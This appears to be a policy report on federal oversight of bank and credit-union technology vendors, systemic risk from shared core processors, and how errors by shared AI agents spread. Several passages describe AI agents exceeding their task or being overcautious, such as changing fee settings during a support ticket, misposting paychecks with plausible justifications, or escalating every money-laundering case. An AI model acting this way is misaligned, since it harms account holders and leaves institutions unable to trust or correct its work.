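Examiners give each vendor a priority ranking based on the risk it poses to its clients. The examination cycle is 24 months for a vendor ranked A, 36 months for B and 48 months for C. Each cycle should include at least one full examination and one interim review.

Examiners separately rate how well the vendor manages its technology, from 1 (best) to 5. They rate its audit function, its management, how it develops and acquires systems, and how it delivers and supports its services, then give an overall rating. A well-run processor with thousands of clients could receive a 1 and still rank A, because so many institutions would suffer if it failed.

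#### Who may read the report

The examination report goes to the vendor's managers and board. The agencies also communicate their findings to its client institutions. But a bank still choosing between two processors usually cannot read the report on either, although that is when it would be most useful. The bank may sign a contract that lasts for years and only then learn of a weakness it would have wanted to negotiate over.

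The OCC asked in its November 2025 request for information whether it should share parts of these reports with more of the banks it regulates. Covington lists two other ideas from the request: a public, searchable database of banks' experiences with vendors, and certification of vendors that offer fair contract terms. ICBA replied that better access to supervisory information about vendors, shared due diligence and more consistent oversight could significantly reduce duplication and compliance costs. It also expected these changes to help community banks negotiate.

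Confidentiality may make a vendor more open about a security hole, and publishing an unrepaired hole would help attackers. Publishing only the overall rating and the number of overdue repairs would carry less of that risk, and a bank comparing two bids could still see which vendor was in trouble.

#### What a supervisor can order

The Act lets the agencies issue regulations and orders to carry it out. Examiners usually begin with written findings and a meeting with the vendor's board, and move to formal enforcement if the vendor does not fix the problem. In April 2011, federal bank regulators issued a consent order against Lender Processing Services, a company that prepared foreclosure documents for mortgage servicers. The company had to hire an independent consultant to review documents its staff had signed.

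Regulators would find it much harder to make banks stop using a core processor. Moving 800 banks' accounts at once could harm customers more than the original fault. It is more realistic to order the vendor to fix a problem by a set date or delay a new product. For an AI agent, the most useful order might be to turn it off and return its work to staff, provided the clients still had staff who could do it.

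The agencies wrote in the 2012 guidelines that a vendor's clients may also have to act on its weaknesses themselves, because they keep "the ultimate responsibility to properly manage their risks". A small bank might get a report of poor controls at its core processor and have no way to improve them, but it could still add its own checks or postpone using an agent until the processor fixes them.

### Whether the Act reaches agents and model providers

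The Act almost certainly covers an AI agent that posts payments or enters loans for a bank, because it covers bookkeeping whether a clerk, an ordinary program or an AI model does it. The same reasoning applies to agents that a core processor uses in its own operations. If an agent changes a bank's fee settings while answering a support ticket, the agent is part of how the processor performs its service, and examiners can ask how the processor controls it.

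A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic is a harder case because it is usually a fourth party. The Act applies to services that a bank has others perform "by contract or otherwise", which might be broad enough to include a model provider. In 2012 the three agencies described their authority more narrowly, as covering companies that "enter into contractual arrangements with their regulated financial institutions". A model provider could also plausibly argue that it sells a general tool, as a database company does, and performs no bookkeeping for anyone. An examiner could plausibly answer that choosing which account receives a paycheck is bookkeeping, even when a model does it.

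Examiners can avoid much of this dispute by asking the core processor how it oversees its model provider. They could require records of the tests it ran before changing models, its agreement with the provider on notice of changes, and evidence that it can return to an earlier version. Examiners would still learn about the model only through the processor, so they would probably miss any weakness the provider had not disclosed to the processor.

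The examination schedule is another difficulty. If a vendor changes the model behind an agent every three months, even a vendor ranked A would run eight versions between full examinations, or four between visits if there is an interim review halfway through. A vendor ranked C would run sixteen between full examinations. Under the 2012 guidelines, examiners are supposed to watch for significant changes in a vendor's products, and the agencies could treat a new model as one. They could also use the guidelines' separate review for software shared by many institutions, which may suit a platform such as Fiserv's agentOS. The program therefore allows earlier checks, but examiners would have to choose to make them.

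### The statement of September 11, 2026

Community banks had complained about core processors for at least a year before the agencies issued their joint statement. ICBA (2025) reported in September that ten community bankers had met a task force of the examination council to discuss their experiences. Two months later, the OCC issued its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), which contains 33 questions on subjects including contract negotiations, billing and due diligence.

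The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists a statement titled "Risk-Based Supervision of Certain Services Provided by Core Providers to Community Banking Organizations". According to Newsroom America's summary, the OCC said the statement clarifies how it supervises core providers and is part of its effort to reduce the burden on community banks. Campbell reported that regulators wanted more supervisory oversight of core providers, which can disrupt banks' due diligence.

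These aims are compatible if examiners spend more time at the core processor and less time asking its clients for paperwork about it. A community bank would probably welcome this change. But the words "risk-based" and "certain services" in the title suggest that examiners would concentrate on the services that could do the most harm. It is unconfirmed whether the agencies will visit more often, share more of their reports or look specifically at AI agents.

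The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), the press release for both the statement on core providers and the proposed guidance, lists the four agencies that proposed the guidance. It is unconfirmed whether the NCUA also signed the statement.

The OCC lists the agencies' action as proposed guidance and a statement, although Campbell's article called it a proposed rule. Neither document has the force of a regulation, so the statement cannot extend the Bank Service Company Act to model providers, give the NCUA a power that Congress has let lapse, or rewrite contracts that banks have already signed. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) cites opaque pricing and deconversion fees, which a bank pays to move its data and operations to another core processor, as reasons a bank's exit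 plan may be useless. An examiner can tell a processor to fix its backups, but a bank that left would still owe the fee.

### The credit union gap

The Bank Service Company Act gives the NCUA no authority over vendors. Congress gave the agency temporary authority over CUSOs and other vendors in the Examination Parity Act of 1998 (Greene 2024, *Third-Party Risks and Credit Unions*), because it worried that computers would fail when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. That authority expired on December 31, 2001.

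Bank regulators can still examine many of the vendors that credit unions use. Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry all serve banks, so an examination of a shared core or payment system may also protect credit unions. The gap in oversight is widest for vendors that serve only credit unions, including some credit union service organizations (CUSOs). Federally insured credit unions serve 145 million members, according to NCUA (2025), but it is unconfirmed how many of these credit unions depend on a vendor that no federal agency can examine.

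#### What the CUSO rule allows

The NCUA has some indirect access to CUSOs. Under its regulations (12 CFR part 712), a credit union may invest in or lend to a CUSO only if the CUSO agrees in writing to follow standard accounting rules, prepare regular financial statements, and give the NCUA complete access to its books and records. The NCUA may also review the CUSO's internal controls. CUSOs file reports directly with the agency, and those doing complex or high-risk work, including information technology, must give more detail.

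The NCUA can ask a CUSO that runs an AI agent to show its records and explain its controls. If the NCUA finds that the agent posts payments to the wrong members, it can recommend a repair in writing but cannot order one. Beyond that, it can only put pressure on the credit unions that own the CUSO, for example by telling them to reduce their exposure. A credit union with $50 million in assets might then be required to reduce its reliance on a core system it cannot quickly replace.

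A vendor that no credit union owns or lends to does not have to sign such an agreement. The NCUA can examine how each credit union manages that vendor, but the vendor can choose whether to cooperate.

#### Calls to restore the power, and the NCUA's change of position

As NCUA chairman, Todd Harper repeatedly asked Congress to restore the agency's authority over vendors. In *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot; Congress must act to eliminate it*, he based his case partly on a sharp rise in cybersecurity risk and growth in the number of CUSOs since 2001. He also argued that credit union members deserve the same protection as bank customers, as CUCollaborate's *FSOC* reported. The NCUA and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, were the only federal financial regulators without power over vendors.

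The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, supported Harper. Its 2023 annual report recommended that Congress give both agencies adequate examination and enforcement powers over vendors. When FSOC approved the report, credit unions were recovering from a ransomware attack on a shared vendor that had affected at least 60 of them. FSOC repeated the recommendation for both agencies in December 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Oversight Council Argues for More Control Over FinTech* (2024).

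A year later, the recommendation seems to have narrowed. FSOC (2025) approved its next annual report on December 11, 2025. A summary by the law firm Orrick (2025) mentions a request that Congress give the FHFA adequate authority over vendors, but does not mention the NCUA. On the same day, the NCUA's chairman told the council about plans to remove burdensome rules and did not ask for power over vendors. The chairman used "parity" to mean that credit unions should be treated comparably with other regulated institutions, whereas Harper had wanted the NCUA to have the same powers as bank regulators.

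*Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline* (Pape, 2026) confirms that the NCUA's position had changed. Nine months before that September 2026 outage, the agency told a federal council that it may no longer need authority to examine vendors like the one that failed. The date fits FSOC's December meeting. That wording leaves the NCUA room to ask for the authority again, but Congress is unlikely to hurry to restore a power that the agency does not clearly want.

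### Why credit union groups have opposed the power

NAFCU, a credit union trade group that has since merged into America's Credit Unions, argued that giving the NCUA authority over vendors would be unnecessary and costly and might not improve supervision. It supported strong cybersecurity protections and national data security standards but did not think this authority was a good way to achieve them.

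Credit unions fund the NCUA, so they have good reason to care about the cost of examining vendors. The agency's budget would probably grow if it hired specialists for this work, and under the bank agencies' model the vendors would pay no fee. A credit union whose core processor is already examined might get little for its money.

Supporters can answer that credit unions already conduct hundreds of separate reviews. If 500 credit unions each spent 40 hours a year reviewing the same vendor, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, while ten examiners working full time for six weeks would spend 2,400. But credit unions would save those hours only if their own examiners accepted the shared findings. If every credit union still had to produce a full file on the vendor, the shared examination would add to the total hours.

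Duplication is a stronger objection for the largest vendors. Fiserv already answers to federal bank examiners, perhaps state examiners, and its clients' auditors. An NCUA team asking about the same data center would take up Fiserv's security staff's time and probably find little. Opponents add that the NCUA can learn from the bank agencies' reports through the examination council, where it has a seat.

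Access to other agencies' reports helps only if another agency has written one. The Act does not cover a core processor that serves only credit unions, because it has no bank clients. Even when a vendor serves both banks and credit unions, bank examiners may concentrate on the products that banks use and skip a system built for credit unions. Congress could reduce the duplication by requiring the NCUA to rely on the bank agencies' work wherever they had recently examined the same service. The NCUA would then need its own examiners mainly for vendors and products that no other agency covers.

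This narrower power would also ease some of the concern about cost. A small CUSO that runs a call center for four credit unions could stay outside the program, while one that runs core systems for a hundred would be inside it. It would still be unclear whether NCUA examiners would do the work well. Examining an AI agent requires people who can test software and question a vendor's statistics, and they are expensive to hire. The NCUA might do better borrowing a few of them from bank regulators than trying to build a whole department.

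### What examination has caught and missed

Outsiders can learn little about how often vendor examinations prevent harm. If an examiner finds that a processor has never tested its backup site and the processor then corrects the problem, the public sees nothing, but if the examiner misses the problem and the site fails, thousands of customers notice. The public record therefore makes examinations look less effective than they are, but doesn't show by how much.

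The examination of Lender Processing Services is one of the few public cases of regulators examining a vendor. It took place in late 2010, after court cases and news reports had exposed false signatures and unchecked statements in foreclosure documents across the mortgage industry. Regulators used their powers to inspect the company's work and order a remedy. But they acted after the faulty documents had reached the courts, so the case is better evidence that supervisors can order repairs than that they can find faults early.

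The outage that hit 23 credit unions in September 2026 is weaker evidence for giving the NCUA new power than it may seem. An examiner would normally ask whether a data center had adequate cooling and whether its clients could switch to another site. Those questions might have led to a repair, or the vendor might have answered them satisfactorily two years before the equipment overheated. The outage shows that a vendor the NCUA cannot examine can fail, but vendors that bank regulators examine have failed too.

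Following the same vendors over time would test whether examinations work better than comparing failure rates at examined and unexamined vendors would. That comparison would be hard to interpret because the agencies examine the largest vendors most closely, and those companies run more systems and draw more attention when something breaks. A study over time could record how many serious weaknesses examiners found, how long repairs took and how many incidents involved a weakness that examiners had missed. The agencies could publish yearly totals without naming any vendor.

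Examination probably works best on things that change slowly, such as backup sites, access controls and the independence of a vendor's auditors. An AI agent's errors, however, can appear and spread between visits. Examiners could catch these errors sooner by requiring vendors to report every model change and send monthly error counts for each agent, then returning early if the counts jump.

Even then, each report would cover only one vendor. Fiserv's agentOS and Abrigo's lending agents both run on Amazon Web Services, and an examiner could find each company's controls sound while both were exposed to the same weakness in Amazon's systems. Someone would have to read the reports together to notice the shared weakness.

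## The view that shared vendors endanger the financial system

Some economists and officials think that if hundreds of institutions lost the same service at once, the harm could reach well beyond the vendor's clients. They also think that only authorities responsible for the whole system, such as the Federal Reserve and FSOC, are in a position to limit that harm. A bank's own review can show whether a vendor suits that bank, and an examination can show whether the vendor is well run, but neither measures the effects of a simultaneous outage.

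### How sensible choices add up to too much dependence

A credit union choosing a core processor looks at price, features and reliability. But its choice also makes that processor's next outage a little worse for the other clients, because one more institution will be calling the same support line, hiring the same contractors and failing to send payments to the other clients' customers. Economists call this an externality, a harm that one party's choice imposes on others.

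Suppose that a big processor saves each client $15,000 a year compared with using one of many small ones, and that it has a serious outage once every ten years. In an outage, each client loses an extra $200 for every client that is down with it. With *n* clients, each loses an average of 20*n* dollars a year this way. Institutions will keep joining until this cost equals the saving, at 750 clients, when none of them is better off than with a small processor. The clients' combined gain is largest at 375 clients, when it is about $2.8 million a year. The next credit union to join would gain about $7,500 a year and cost the others about $7,500, and every one after that would cost the others more than it gained.

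Each of the 750 vendor files could be accurate and still omit this. A client that knew how many other clients the vendor had could work out its own share of the extra cost, but it would have no reason to pay for theirs. The American Banker opinion article *As banks rely more on vendor platforms, the compliance burden shifts* similarly argues that a bank can assess its vendors thoroughly and still face a failure it cannot detect or contain.

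The example shows the direction of the incentives' effect but not its size. If the extra cost per client were $2 instead of $200, the best size would be 37,500 clients, far more than there are banks and credit unions in the country. Most of the disagreement about this view is over how large that extra cost is.

The same incentives affect how closely clients watch a vendor. Kotidis and Schreft (2023) point out in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* that banks sharing a vendor are tempted to leave the monitoring to one another, especially when they cannot see how good its security is. High switching costs make this worse, because when clients seldom leave, the vendor has less reason to improve and they have less reason to check. *Disciplining Digital Risk* (2025) compares the systemic side of a bank's cybersecurity to a public good, which nobody wants to pay for even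 though everyone benefits from it.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), three economists at the New York Fed, suggest in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* that a bank preparing for an attack may not anticipate that other banks will probably be in trouble at the same time. For example, a small bank's outage plan might rely on a consultant who has promised to help thirty other clients on the same weekend.

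Eisenbach and colleagues accept that a shared vendor may be more secure than a small institution's own systems. They propose public help with the costs that individual banks leave out, such as backup facilities for important markets, which would benefit the system more than any one bank that paid for them. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical model in which firms spend too little on security and a required minimum corrects this.

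US regulation aims mainly at making vendors' products safe and gives authorities little "direct visibility" into vendors' daily activities, according to the Boston Fed's *More banks rely on outside tech service providers* (2025), a summary of a paper by staff at three regional Federal Reserve Banks. By contrast, a 2023 British law lets the government designate a vendor as critical, after which financial regulators can demand information from it, investigate it and enforce rules.

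### When a vendor failure would be systemic

A failure can be expensive for hundreds of institutions without being systemic. Brookings' *The future of financial stability and cyber risk* explains that economists who study financial stability usually focus less on the event that starts a crisis than on the weaknesses that let it spread. Brando, Kotidis and colleagues (2022) apply this approach to cyberattacks by asking how the financial system could amplify one. How much the system amplifies a shared vendor's failure depends mostly on size, speed, substitutes and confidence.

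The size of a disruption is the share of the country's payments, deposits or lending that it stops. A disruption can affect many institutions and still be small, because a thousand small credit unions hold less money than one of the biggest banks.

Speed is how soon the harm arrives compared with how soon anyone can respond. A bank expecting a $3 million wire at four in the afternoon may need the money that evening, but it can usually wait a week for a late management report.

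Substitutes are other ways to do the vendor's job. An outage is much less serious if tellers can process withdrawals on paper and staff can enter urgent wires by hand. Another processor doesn't help if moving to it takes a year.

When confidence falls, people who have lost nothing may start to protect themselves against losses. Customers of an unaffected bank may withdraw cash, and other banks may hold back payments, because they do not know which banks are in trouble.

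All of these problems can be worse when markets are already under stress. In a follow-up study, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee found that the payment system was about 50 percent more vulnerable to a cyberattack during such stress at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What a real attack did to payments

The best evidence comes from a multi-day cyberattack on a vendor that some banks used for core services. Kotidis and Schreft first described it in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), without naming the vendor or giving the dates. When the vendor discovered the attack, it took its systems offline, and its clients lost their usual connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks.

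The study covers more than 50 clients, including some credit unions, but the average client was in the top tenth of US banks by assets. Kotidis and Schreft had a confidential client list and a record of every Fedwire payment. They measured how each bank's payments changed from the same weekday a week earlier, then compared clients with other banks paying the same recipients on the same day. The attack had its largest effect on the first day, when it reduced the number of payments clients sent by 33 percent and their value by 46 percent. By the last day, the reductions were 11 and 18 percent.

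Clients could still send payments through a web page or by telephone, usually no more than three per call. Many were slow to switch, and only 74 percent sent any payment on the first day, compared with 93 percent normally. Other banks kept paying them, so their reserves, the money they hold at the Federal Reserve, rose 16 percent relative to other banks' reserves.

Banks that had no connection to the vendor ran short of funds instead. For each additional 1 percent of a bank's incoming payments that normally came from the vendor's clients, its receipts fell by about 0.7 percent on the first day. The effect was almost twice as large at small banks as at large ones. Some small banks borrowed from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility. Larger banks borrowed in the market, and the very largest used their reserves.

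The disruption spread no further, partly because the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. When Kotidis and Schreft counted only payments made during normal hours, the affected bystanders sent significantly less than usual on the first day. When they included evening payments, the drop was not quite statistically significant.

The vendor's clients normally sent 0.7 percent of Fedwire payments by value, so a 46 percent drop disrupted 0.32 percent of the total. Their payments fell 72 percent from the week before, which would put the disrupted share at about 0.5 percent. The long outage at a major vendor caused real trouble at particular banks but hardly affected the system as a whole.

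The outcome for a vendor with only small clients is harder to judge. Such clients would send less money but might also cope less well. According to the 2023 draft, a client's size made almost no difference to how far its payments fell. But in the final version, published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) write, "Large banks performed better." If so, a credit union with two people trained to send wires by hand would probably have had a worse first day than the average client in the study.

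### What simulations add

Eisenbach and colleagues simulated attacks on each of Fedwire's 250 operating days in 2018. In their basic version, an attacked bank receives payments all day but sends none, while every other bank makes the payments it actually made that day. A bank counts as impaired if it ends the day with reserves more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days, which is unusually low but well short of insolvency.

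An attack on one of the five banks most active on Fedwire would impair, on average, 6 percent of the other institutions, but these would hold 38 percent of bank assets. In the later journal article (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee 2022), the share of assets is 31 percent.

The researchers also tested a shared-vendor scenario, using the real client list of a company that manages data and systems for large and medium-sized banks. If all its clients stopped sending payments, banks holding an average of 60 percent of all bank assets would be impaired, a figure that appears to include the clients. This is the strongest number for the systemic view, but it is weak evidence about a vendor to community banks.

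For small banks, the economists looked for the smallest group of domestic banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the top five banks. They found such a group on 23 of the 250 days, with an average of 24 banks. On half of those days, five or fewer banks were enough. A computer picked these groups as worst cases, and no vendor is known to serve exactly those banks.

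The other 227 days, nine out of ten, may be more informative. In this simulation, adding another small bank to an outage can only reduce what the top five banks receive, so the most severe case is an outage of all the small banks. Even if every small domestic bank in the data had stopped sending payments for a day, the top five's reserves would have stayed above the impairment threshold on those 227 days.

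The simulation behind that result lasts one day, assumes that nobody panics, and tests only whether the biggest banks run low, so it would miss severe trouble among the small banks themselves. It also leaves out credit unions, though they send less than half a percent of Fedwire payments by value. Adding US branches of foreign banks with under $10 billion in assets raised the number of vulnerable days from 23 to 180, mainly because some of these branches send very large payments.

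#### Newer studies of vendors and AI suppliers

Chang and colleagues studied the vendors shared by the 100 largest US banks and the 100 largest other financial companies, using data from CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk. They rated about 55 percent of roughly 200 shared vendors as high risk, compared with 27 percent of the banks. They also estimated that extreme losses from attacks on vendors and other shared suppliers could be about 60 times those from routine incidents.

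That multiple adds together the six worst scenarios, so it is easy to misread. For banks, the most expensive single scenario would cost $83.9 billion in the worst one in a thousand simulations, about 24 times the routine figure, but its median cost was only $0.1 billion. The smallest bank in the sample had roughly $6 billion to $8 billion in assets, so the study covers few small institutions. It also did not count losses that spread from one firm to another, which would raise the true total.

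*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) models an attack on an AI vendor in an artificial system of 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, 132 of them community banks. In the model, a compromised vendor can infect other vendors that share a client with it, damage its clients' operations and, through loans between banks, cause defaults elsewhere. Average losses from an attack on a top-tier vendor were 8.3 times those from an attack on a middle-tier one, although the top-tier vendors scored only 3.1 times as high on importance.

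Leytes, who works for the financial crime software company NICE Actimize, concludes that concentration among AI vendors is a "first-order" problem for financial stability. The study cannot support that conclusion because its vendors, banks and attack histories are all synthetic, and Leytes warns that none of its numbers is a forecast for a real institution. The study shows that losses could grow faster than a vendor's importance if contagion worked as the model assumes, but nobody has yet tested those assumptions on real AI suppliers.

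### How much money small institutions hold

Small institutions make up a large share of the country's banks and credit unions but hold a modest share of its money. Insured credit unions had $2.48 trillion in assets in March, according to the NCUA's *Quarterly Credit Union Data Summary* (2026).

Credit unions had $1.73 trillion in loans, equal to 81.5 percent of their deposits, according to the NCUA, so their deposits were about $2.12 trillion. Banks had $25.1 trillion in assets, $18.1 trillion in domestic deposits and $13.2 trillion in loans in the third quarter of 2025, according to the FDIC. Credit unions therefore hold about 9 percent of the two groups' combined assets, 10 percent of the deposits and 12 percent of the loans. These figures include a few very large credit unions.

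Under the FDIC's definition, community banks have in recent years held a little over a tenth of bank assets, a slightly larger share of deposits and about 15 percent of loans. Other definitions give different shares, and the exact figures for 2026 are unconfirmed. Community banks and credit unions together hold roughly a fifth of the country's bank and credit union assets and deposits, and about a quarter of the loans.

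Fiserv's 3,000 core customers make up about 35 percent of all US banks and credit unions. If they were typical small institutions, they would hold about 7 percent of assets, 8 percent of deposits and 9 percent of loans. The real shares could be higher, because some customers, such as First Interstate Bank, have well over $10 billion in assets. If the 25 percent market share that Fiserv reports is a share of deposits, its core customers hold about three times the deposits estimated here. However, Fiserv's sixteen core systems would seldom all fail at the same time.

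Small institutions look much bigger when measured by the number of people they serve. Credit union membership equals more than 40 percent of the US population, though some people belong to more than one credit union. An outage affecting a large share of those members could be a national emergency for households but have little effect on Fedwire payments.

Amazon's cloud service supports both Fiserv's agentOS and Abrigo's agents, and according to Chang and colleagues, at least 95 of the 100 largest banks use it too. A fault there could affect small and large institutions at the same time. The small institutions' small share of the money would then no longer limit the damage.

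### Why many small failures might stay small

Skeptics can accept all these incentives and still doubt that they create systemic risk. Locked accounts at five hundred credit unions are a serious problem, but most of the members' employers, landlords and shops bank elsewhere. The simulation of small banks and the real attack both support this view. In the attack, disruption at even fairly large clients affected less than 1 percent of Fedwire payments.

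The United States also has protections for times when banks are in trouble. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each institution, so most people don't need to fear losing their savings. A solvent bank waiting for payments can borrow from the Federal Reserve, as some did during the attack. Chang and colleagues cite work by economists Darrell Duffie and Joshua Younger, who concluded that these emergency loans might prevent cyberattacks from causing bank runs.

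Another worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. If the government called a core processor systemic, clients might assume the government would never let it fail. They might then spend less on backup plans, and small banks might pick the processor because it seemed officially safe, making it even larger.

The effect of labeling a vendor systemic depends largely on what comes with the label. A promise of rescue would create moral hazard, while compulsory tests at the vendor's expense would make systemic status less attractive. But clients may expect a rescue whatever the law says. An authority could try to discourage this expectation by requiring them to practice working without the vendor for a day.

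### How the harm could still spread

National totals can hide how much one area depends on a single vendor. If three of a county's four lenders use the same core banking system, an outage could hold up a builder's loan payment, a farmer's seed purchase and a shop's payroll at the same time. The fourth lender might be unable to take on new borrowers that week. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that an attack on one of the largest banks would severely disrupt almost 10 percent of US metropolitan areas, and that places with less competition are more vulnerable. They did not estimate the effects of an attack on a vendor that serves small banks. A delay of a few days would probably postpone local lending more than reduce it, so this argument is strongest for outages that last weeks.

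The evidence is stronger for payment chains, because a real attack left banks short of money even though they had never hired the vendor. A community bank that uses a different processor from its neighbors can therefore still depend on theirs.

Simultaneous withdrawals are the least certain of the three. A bank whose systems are down may be unable to pay out, so depositors have less to gain by withdrawing before others do. But Eisenbach and colleagues warn that uncertainty about which institutions have been hit could set off withdrawals from healthy ones. The attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied is not an example of this.

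The Federal Reserve might be able to cover even a bad run on small institutions. The average credit union has about $500 million in deposits, so if 300 average ones each lost a tenth of their deposits in a week, they would need $15 billion. By contrast, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that an attack on one of the largest banks would leave other banks $122 billion short on the first day alone. The Federal Reserve could easily lend $15 billion, provided each credit union had already arranged to borrow and pledged collateral.

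A more basic limit of emergency lending is that, during an outage, a vendor's client may have plenty of money but no quick way to send it, so another loan does nothing for its customers. Deposit insurance does not help a member with a frozen debit card either, because it pays out only when an institution fails. Manual procedures and a fast restart help the clients more than cash does. Kotidis and Schreft estimate that without the clients' workarounds, the disruption to Fedwire would have been more than twice as large.

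### Wrong entries are a different kind of failure

All of this evidence concerns attacks and outages, in which payments stop. If an AI agent posts money to the wrong accounts, payments continue and the backups copy the bad entries. Leytes notes that a corrupted model could weaken credit or fraud decisions for weeks before anyone could measure the losses. But Leytes still models corrupted output and lost service the same way, as damage to a bank's operations.

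Wrong entries might do less harm to the system than an outage of similar reach. A paycheck posted to the wrong member's account is still in the credit union, and staff can often move it back. In the earlier example of 500 credit unions sharing an agent, errors cost up to $37.5 million a year. That is painful for the people affected but tiny compared with $2.12 trillion in deposits.

The danger would rise sharply if institutions stopped trusting their own balances. Eisenbach and colleagues think a bank with corrupted records would probably stop sending payments while it rebuilt the records, because Fedwire payments are final. The wrong entries would then cause an outage, and existing studies give some idea of how it would affect the payment system, but much less of how long it would last. The vendor in the real attack could end the disruption by cleaning its systems and reconnecting its clients.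 But if 500 credit unions doubted their balances, each would have to work out which entries were wrong before it could safely reopen.

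## How one agent's error reaches many institutions

The risk a shared AI agent adds depends partly on whether its errors differ from ordinary software bugs. Core processors have shipped the same code to hundreds of clients for decades, and a bug in an interest calculation also gives every client a wrong answer without interrupting service. A skeptic can reasonably argue that an agent's error is another such bug and that vendors already know how to contain bugs.

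The main difference is that an agent's error is harder to reproduce. An engineer can rerun a conventional program and trace a wrong loan rate to a line of code, but an agent may handle the same file correctly the second time, and it usually gives a plausible reason for whatever it did. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) ran a commercial model 960 times across 32 made-up financial cases, and one decision departed from the model's usual answer. In that run, the model turned a clear credit approval into a referral because of a single delinquency. Han warns that one deviation is not enough to estimate an error rate. Still, an auditor who saw only that decision would have had little reason to question it.

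### From the model to the account record

A credit union's agent for payment exceptions relies on a provider's model, the vendor's instructions and tools, the vendor's release process, the credit union's own settings and the core record. How far a fault spreads depends on which of these it starts in.

A fault in the model can reach the most institutions, because several vendors may use the same model. It might go offline, misread a certain kind of file or start deciding differently after an update. Han tested updates by giving the 32 cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case. The third and fourth each differed from the original decision in about three cases, always toward caution, such as holding a stock instead of buying it. Those cases were not the same for the two releases, so a vendor that only counted changed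 decisions would have seen no difference between them.

A provider can also change a model's answers without telling anyone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited Claude Fable's help with a small class of requests in a way "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and later reversed the decision. A core processor would struggle to test for a change like this, though this one had nothing to do with banking.

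The vendor writes the agent's instructions and builds the tools the agent uses to read accounts and post payments. If the instructions treat a one-digit mismatch as a typing error, the agent may credit a paycheck to the member with the closest account number, and may do so at every institution that runs it. Han also kept one small model fixed and changed only the arrangement of agents around it. A single agent and a group of ten each gave the same verdict on a case every time, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. Vendors use much stronger models, so the gap may be smaller in their products, but a vendor could still change decisions at all its clients by rearranging the agents, without changing the model.

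The release process determines how many institutions receive a faulty version on the same day, which could be 25 or 500. It can also create faults, for example by installing a new tool alongside instructions written for the old one.

An institution's settings usually affect only that institution. If a credit union means to send exceptions above $2,000 to a clerk but someone types $20,000, no other client shares the mistake. But a badly chosen default affects every client that leaves it in place, which could be 400 of 500. An accepted default is a simple case of the problem raised in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026), which argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems that they did not design and cannot see into.

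A wrong entry in one institution's core record can lead to more errors there if the agent relies on it later. If the agent mistakenly changes an employer's payroll instructions to point to the wrong member, the next paycheck goes to that member without raising an exception. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot in real time and can compound if it keeps working in a bank's systems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar process among trading agents, whose shared errors build up because each agent acts on conditions that the others have already changed.

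### Stoppages and wrong actions

An agent can fail by stopping or by doing the wrong thing. People notice a stoppage within minutes, because payments queue up, apps show error messages and customers call. A wrong action can look correct until a member's paycheck doesn't arrive or an auditor happens to sample the affected file.

Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week of November 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched patches for security flaws that AI had found. Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed the outages to real-time AI security patching and told customers their money was safe. AI had found flaws faster than the banks could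 safely repair them. These outages became public at once, which seldom happens with a misposted paycheck, but none of these banks is small and no account describes an agent handling payments as the cause.

Wrong actions can even make a system look more reliable. With one agent, the small model's system cleared some of the eight money-laundering cases and escalated others. When Han expanded it to 40 agents, its answers became very consistent because it escalated all eight. A vendor that measured only consistency would have counted this as good performance, although the system could no longer tell the cases apart.

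### The same average, very different years

As an invented example, suppose 500 institutions each have a 2 percent chance a year of a serious agent fault. The expected number hit is 500 × 0.02, or 10 a year, whether or not they share a vendor. Sharing a vendor changes how far the number hit in a given year can stray from 10.

Let *n* be the number of institutions, *p* the yearly chance of a fault at each, and *r* the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their faults are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number hit is

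*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Each institution adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, plus *r* times that amount for each of the *n* − 1 other institutions it could fail alongside. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical year strays from the average.

| Correlation *r* | Expected number hit | Standard deviation | If one institution is hit, average number of others hit |
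|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22 | 59 |
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 499 |

If faults are independent, between 4 and 16 institutions have trouble in nearly every year, and more than 20 do in fewer than two years out of a thousand. If all faults have one cause, on average 49 years out of 50 pass with no trouble, and in the remaining year all 500 institutions fail together. Engineers call the second case common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many institutions because they share the faulty part.

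The middle row may be the most useful because it shows the large effect of a correlation that sounds small, 0.1. When one credit union has a fault, the chance that any other given credit union has one rises from 2 percent to about 12 percent. Over 500 institutions, this makes the standard deviation seven times as large as it would be with no correlation.

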